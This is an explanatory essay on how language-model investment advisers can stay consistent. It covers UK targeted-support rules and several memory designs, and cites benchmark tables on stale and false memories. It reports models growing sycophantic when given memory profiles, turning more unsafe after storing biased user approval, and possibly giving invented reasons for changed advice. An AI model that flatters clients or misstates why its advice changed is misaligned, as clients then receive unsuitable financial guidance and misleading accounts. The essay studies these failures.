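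Suppose a firm wants to help people who hold more cash than they need for emergencies. It might include clients with more than a year's expenses in the bank and exclude those who have credit card debt or need the money within five years. It then suggests that everyone who qualifies invest monthly in a diversified fund.

Two clients in the same segment therefore get the same suggestion, which is a strong form of consistency across clients. But similar clients can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. If the cutoff is five years, a client who needs her money in five years and one month gets the suggestion, and one who needs it two months sooner doesn't. A continuous formula can't easily solve this, because each segment has only one suggestion, although that suggestion may mention several suitable products. The firm can reduce this problem by setting the cutoff where either outcome would do little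 harm.

The rules require firms to define a segment in enough detail to judge whether a suggestion is suitable, but forbid the level of detail that would amount to a comprehensive look at a person's circumstances. Firms therefore can't keep adding characteristics until everyone in a segment is nearly identical. According to the FCA's guidance page for firms, *Targeted support* (2026), complex situations, such as drawing an income from a pension, will usually need more characteristics than investing spare cash. Firms may make reasonable assumptions about the people in a segment. But if a wrong assumption would create more than a negligible risk of an unsuitable suggestion, the firm has to include that fact among the characteristics it checks.

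The rules also require a firm that thinks its information about a client may be wrong or out of date to verify it with her before placing her in a segment. A firm that used a language model to interview clients would need to do the same for any answer the model might have misread.

Rare facts are harder to handle consistently. The firm must not make the suggestion if it knows, or reasonably ought to know, something that indicates it may be unsuitable for this client. The firm doesn't have to look for such facts beyond what the service requires. If one client mentions an illness that may force her to stop work, the firm can ask for more details, try another segment or end the process. Another client with the same illness who doesn't mention it may get the suggestion. This inconsistency should be limited to facts the firm didn't foresee, because it is supposed to list the foreseeable ones as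 excluding characteristics and check every client for them.

When the firm makes the suggestion, it has to tell the client which characteristics define her group and that the suggestion is meant for the group, not for her specifically. She can then see which facts about her decided the result, unlike users of a general chat assistant. But another firm may group its clients differently and suggest something else.

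Clients who want a more personal option will be able to get advice on a single question, such as how to invest a lump sum. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) contains final rules to make this advice easier for firms to give. The rules take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*. The firm makes an individual recommendation based on a limited set of the client's circumstances, so it doesn't have to fix one suggestion per group beforehand. If it uses a language model to decide what to recommend, it will have to find its own way to treat similar clients alike.

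## Can memory prevent contradictions between sessions?

A fixed rule gives the 45-year-old the same portfolio whenever she gives the same answers. If her answers change between March and September, the rule alone can't detect or explain the difference. Feng and colleagues name memory as the other remedy for contradictory advice. An adviser with memory can compare the two sets of answers and say what changed, but it can also store a wrong fact and use it for years.

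### Why a model can't notice its own contradictions

A language model computes its answer from the text in the prompt and from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Talking to a client doesn't normally change those numbers. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes language models as stateless across interactions by default. Nothing from the March conversation reaches the September one unless other software puts it in the prompt.

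Without that software, the model's recommendation in March, whether 60% stocks or 20%, doesn't affect the probabilities it computes in September. The adviser from the earlier example, which usually recommends 60%, will therefore give a different figure in September than in March nearly half the time.

Users don't always realise that a model may have no memory of earlier sessions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes someone who asked a model to redo "the previous programming problem you solved". The model asked for more detail but didn't say that it had no memory of the problem. A client who asks why the advice has changed since March could get a similarly unhelpful reply, or an invented reason.

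### Four ways to remember

The simplest way to give a model memory between sessions is to paste every earlier conversation into the prompt, so that it can read what the client said and what it recommended. But long histories take a lot of computation to process and eventually exceed the model's input limit.

A profile store holds short statements about the client, such as "has a moderate risk tolerance", that a language model extracts from each conversation. The software adds these statements to later prompts. The client can read and edit the profile, but it may leave out what the adviser recommended and why.

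With retrieval, the software stores past passages with their embeddings, then finds those closest in meaning to the new question and adds them to the prompt. A search for "How much should I hold in stocks?" will probably find the March discussion of stocks, but it may miss a June remark about viewing a house. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) notes that this method can return facts on the right subject from the wrong time. Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model receives it. In an example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), four memory systems had all stored a user's objection, but only one passed it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

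An advice record is a structured entry containing the recommendation, the facts behind it, the reason and the model version. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) uses a similar method for counselling software, which writes notes after each session on the counsellor's observations, the goals and the client's assignments, so the next session doesn't need the full transcript. Feng and colleagues want advisers to log inputs, versions and decision rules so auditors can reconstruct a recommendation. The adviser could also use this log when the client returns.

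ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all remember users across sessions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes their memories as mostly preferences and facts extracted from past conversations. ChatGPT may save them after each turn and Claude at the end of a session. Leaked copies of the assistants' hidden instructions suggest that the software usually inserts a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. The memories are therefore more like a user profile than a record of past advice, although the companies can change these products at any time.

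### From March to September

Suppose the adviser uses the scoring formula from the previous section and saved this record in March 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Client and purpose | The 45-year-old; retirement savings only |
| Facts | Born 1981; needs the money in March 2046; moderate risk tolerance; 5 months of expenses in cash; medium income security |
| Source of the facts | Client confirmed the form on 4 March 2026 |
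| Recommendation | 60% stocks |
| Reason | Long horizon, limited by moderate risk tolerance and modest cash savings |
| Produced by | Formula version 1; model version used for the interview |
| Replaces | No earlier record |

The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) recommends storing whom an entry concerns, where it came from, when it applied and how it has changed, and several fields in the record follow this advice. The record also gives the horizon as a date, such as "March 2046", because "needs the money in 20 years" would be out of date by September.

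In September the client asks, "Should I really still have 60% in stocks? The news has been awful." The software finds her record by client number, which is more reliable than searching for similar text. The adviser shows her the March facts and asks which have changed. She now has six months of expenses in cash and a horizon of 19.5 years. The formula gives 60.5%, so the adviser keeps its recommendation of 60% and explains that neither the news nor these small changes alter her plan.

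Suppose instead that she wants to buy a house with the money in three years. The formula allows at most 5% in stocks for each year until she needs the money, so her limit is now 15%. The adviser should tell her that the recommendation has fallen from 60% to 15% because she needs the money in three years instead of twenty.

If several facts have changed, the software can apply each change separately to show which one affects the recommendation. Suppose she now also calls herself bold. That alone would raise the recommendation from 60% to 75%, while the new horizon alone would lower it to 15%. Both changes together also give 15%, because the ceiling applies regardless of her risk tolerance. The adviser should therefore give the horizon as the reason.

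Under this procedure, if the March recommendation was a mistake and the facts haven't changed, the adviser will repeat the mistake. It should therefore work out a new recommendation before looking at the old one, then compare the two.

| Material facts | Fresh recommendation | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Close to the old one | Keep the old figure |
| Unchanged | Clearly different | Check whether the model or rule has changed, or whether one answer was wrong; explain any correction |
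| Changed | Close to the old one | Keep the old figure and say that the new facts don't alter it |
| Changed | Clearly different | Give the new figure and name the fact responsible |

When a formula sets the percentage, "clearly different" can mean a gap of more than 5 points. This threshold needs more care when a language model chooses the percentage, because its answers to the same client can vary. If they have a standard deviation of 4 points, two single answers will differ by more than 5 points about 38% of the time. If the adviser averages five answers in each session, this falls to about 5%.

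When the model or rule has also changed, the adviser can run the client's March facts through the September version. If the result is 55% instead of 60%, the update caused that drop, and any further difference comes from the client's new facts.

### Stale facts

Clients rarely mention that a stored fact is out of date. The 45-year-old might ask in June how mortgages work and never bring up her investment horizon again.

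Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models draw the right conclusion from such hints. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg. They hid the two conversations among many unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total, and asked three questions about each scenario. One asked directly whether the old fact was still true, one took it for granted ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one asked for practical help, such as a plan for this week's commute. These are the percentages of acceptable answers:

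| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Practical help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The first three systems had the earlier conversations in their prompts, so having the full transcript doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o mini couldn't fit everything, so the researchers removed some of the unrelated conversations. Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but mostly accepted the same fact when the question presupposed it. For example, a client who asks "Since I don't need this money for 20 years, should I buy more stocks?" presupposes the 20-year horizon.

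LightMem is an existing memory system that combines extraction and retrieval. For the direct questions and those that presupposed the old fact, it retrieved the newer information 77.5% of the time. Even when the model had this information, it failed on 99% of the questions that presupposed the old fact. One reason is that LightMem rarely updated old entries. When new information arrived, the outdated entry was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

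CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision as soon as new information arrives. It labels each affected entry as one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown. It also checks related facts, so news of a broken leg can affect the entry about cycling. In investment advice, if a client asked about mortgages, the system could change the stored investment horizon to "unknown", and the adviser would then ask about it before recommending anything.

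The prototype's overall score is impressive for such a weak model, but it gave acceptable practical help, which includes advice, in only 37.5% of cases. Chao and colleagues designed both the prototype and the test, so the prototype needs a trial on someone else's scenarios.

### False memories

A stored fact may have been wrong from the start. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a model makes at least one error 18% of the time when it fills in a ten-field form. If it fills in a new form for each of ten sessions, about 87% of clients will have at least one session with an error. If it stores the first form and reuses it, 18% of clients will have an error, but it will affect all ten of their sessions. The average number of faulty sessions per client is 1.8 either way. Memory concentrates the errors on fewer clients, and a test of consistency between sessions won't detect them because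 the same errors appear in every session.

The adviser should therefore ask the client to confirm a fact before saving it, and has to distinguish lasting facts from temporary ones. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that would save "I usually spend forty dollars" but apply "only sixty tonight" to that evening's task alone. An investment adviser should likewise not record "I can't face any risk this week" as a permanent risk tolerance.

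Even an accurate extract can mislead if it leaves out the adviser's side of the conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, invented conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief and an assistant responds. They then put a related question to a model, with either the whole conversation in the prompt or only the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. The main measure was how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the answer that the user's belief suggested. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

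| Earlier conversation supplied as | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The memory systems often kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the switching rate for moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. So if a client says that stocks always recover within two years and the adviser corrects her, the record should include the correction and whether she accepted it.

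Warning the model that memories may be mistaken reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the extracts with a summary of both sides, about the same length, reduced it to 12.8%, and the model also recalled facts slightly better in a separate test. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend relying on such summaries alone, because their version couldn't update old ones.

### Conflicting entries

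Suppose the store contains "moderate risk tolerance" from March and "bold" from June. The obvious rule is to use the newer entry, but whether that works depends on why they differ. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, distinguish three cases:

- The client's situation has changed, so the new entry should replace the old one.
- The new entry is false. For example, the model may have recorded something she said about her brother.
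- Both entries are true under different conditions. She may be moderate about her retirement savings and bold about a small fund for her son.

The newest-entry rule works only in the first case. Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems and found that their strengths varied across these cases. Long histories and similar but irrelevant memories made performance worse. The systems sometimes gave a correct final answer without finding the right memory, so a tester needs to check both the answer and the memory.

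A conflict between sessions is easier to interpret if the memory stores the change. *TransMem* (2026) links old and new preferences in a "transition record" and got the best overall scores on two memory benchmarks with two Qwen models. *Jarvis* gives each personal fact a period of validity and a link to the entry it replaces. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved fact, which guards against false updates but would miss the hint about mortgages. An investment adviser could combine the two approaches by asking the client about a hint and changing the record only after she replies.

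### Mistakes that memory preserves

An adviser that looks up past advice may follow a bad precedent, especially if the client liked it. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 108 questions from seven fields, including finance. They gave each model a mix of correct and misleading memories and asked related questions in three rounds, storing its answers after each. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient answers.

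DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers in 84%, 83% and 81% of cases over the three rounds without feedback, and in 85%, 86% and 89% with it. For Llama 3.3, the rates were 82%, 84% and 81% without feedback, and 83%, 87% and 90% with it. For these two models, storing earlier answers made later ones worse only when biased approval was stored with them. The high starting rates left little room for an increase. The researchers also designed these memories to mislead the models, so the results don't show how often ordinary memories do so.

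The result suggests that a client's satisfaction, as noted in an advice record, should not count as evidence that the advice was good. A client who has just had a profitable year will probably approve of her portfolio even if it was far too risky for her.

Safety instructions combined with a tool for correcting memories reduced the rate of unsafe first-round answers from 76.9% to 20.4% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 88.9% to 58.9% for GPT-4o. The tool helps only if the model recognises that a memory is wrong, which is more likely if it works out a new recommendation before reading the old one.

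### Does personal context change the advice?

Even accurate memories can affect advice on unrelated matters. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile extracted from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least suggest that the person had done something wrong.

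| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

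The conflicts were the same for every student, so a student could get a different verdict by switching memory on. The profile may not be the whole cause, because the prompt also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Length alone may also have had an effect, since Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when given long conversations that contained nothing about the student. GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its result suggests the problem is avoidable.

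Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a broader problem, in which memories from one part of a person's life affect answers about another. They tested 18 models on 200 questions with irrelevant memories in the prompt. The memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 4%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause this problem and counted a failure if any of three answers was distorted.

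It is hard to filter out irrelevant memories without also losing useful ones. When the software passed on only memories with an embedding similarity of at least 60% to the question, the average distortion rate fell from 50% to 0%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the memories, both changes were smaller. Distortion fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

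An investment adviser can avoid solving this problem in general by looking up the same list of material facts for every client and leaving the rest of the conversation out of the recommendation step. Users may also prefer this. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work, participants generally preferred memory limited to one project over personal memory that applied everywhere.

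### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure how often an investment adviser contradicts its earlier recommendation with and without memory. Jain and colleagues ran a similar study on personal advice, but they compared answers with and without a history rather than two sessions with the same client. Bakshi and colleagues tested clarifying questions but supplied the client's earlier risk answer themselves, so they didn't test whether a memory system could store and find it.

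A researcher could test this by adapting the investor simulator that Gong and colleagues built, using the same adviser with its memory switched on or off. Each simulated client would ask for advice in March and again in September, when they would give the same facts, state a change or only hint at one. Some clients' records would also include a deliberately bad recommendation from March. Good memory should reduce unwanted changes in the advice without making the adviser miss real changes in the client's situation or repeat the planted mistake.

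### Steadier for each client, less equal between clients

Suppose the 45-year-old and her identical neighbour first consult the chat assistant in March, and by chance it recommends 60% stocks to her and 50% to him. If the assistant remembers these answers and relies on them in later sessions, neither client gets contradictory advice, but their recommendations stay 10 percentage points apart. Without memory, each session would produce a new random recommendation, and after ten sessions the neighbours' averages would typically differ by about 2 points.

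Model updates have a similar effect. If a new model recommends 55% instead of 60%, a returning client may keep 60% because her circumstances haven't changed, while a similar new client gets 55%. The firm has to decide whether avoiding a small change for existing clients justifies treating new ones differently.

Memory also exposes the model to more irrelevant facts that could affect its advice. If the neighbour mentions his football club once, a profile store may add it to every later prompt. If only one of the two clients has mentioned a pension, the adviser will have more information about that client, even though their finances are the same.

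Memory of one client can't make her advice consistent with other clients' advice. For that, the adviser needs a case store, a collection of past clients' facts and recommendations that it can search for similar cases. The neighbour's adviser could find that most people like him were told 60%, and give him the same figure.

However, copying the closest case is risky. Suppose the first client needs her money in 20 years, and each later client differs only in needing it two years sooner than the one before. If the adviser copies the most similar earlier case each time, the ninth client, who needs her money in four years, will still get 60% stocks, while the formula with its ceiling would give her 20%. Each step looks reasonable, but the advice never responds to the shrinking horizon. A case store also preserves any bias in past advice, such as lower stock allocations for women.

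Using past cases as a check is safer. The adviser makes its own recommendation, compares it with the median for perhaps twenty similar cases that staff have reviewed, and refers the case to a person if the difference is large.

### Correction and deletion

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends letting users inspect and edit their memories, choose how long the system keeps them, and have some conversations that it doesn't remember. Corrections should also reach any summaries based on the old entry. *Voice Agents* identifies applying a correction to decisions already in progress as the hardest step. If the client corrects her investment horizon while the software is preparing a trade, it has to stop the trade as well as edit the profile.

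Restoring a backup of the memory store can bring back entries that the client has since deleted. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests returning to an earlier version when errors accumulate. A firm that does this needs a list of deletions to apply again afterward. The firm may also be legally required to keep records of its advice. If so, it can remove a fact from the memory that shapes future recommendations and keep the old record in a separate archive.

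In a store of past cases, a bad recommendation is more dangerous than a wrong fact about a client, because the adviser may copy it for many other clients. If the firm recorded a past client's horizon as 20 years when it was really 10, her own advice was wrong, but "20 years, 60% stocks" may still be a sound example for someone else. Deleting a case with a bad recommendation doesn't correct the advice already copied from it, so each record should list the cases that influenced it.

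A case store also exposes one client's information to a system that talks to others. Removing names may not be enough, since a 45-year-old vet who has just sold the only practice in a small town is easy to recognise. The software can reduce this risk by giving the model only the median recommendation for a large enough group of clients. The firm's staff could instead write invented cases with approved recommendations, which would contain no client data and be easy to correct.
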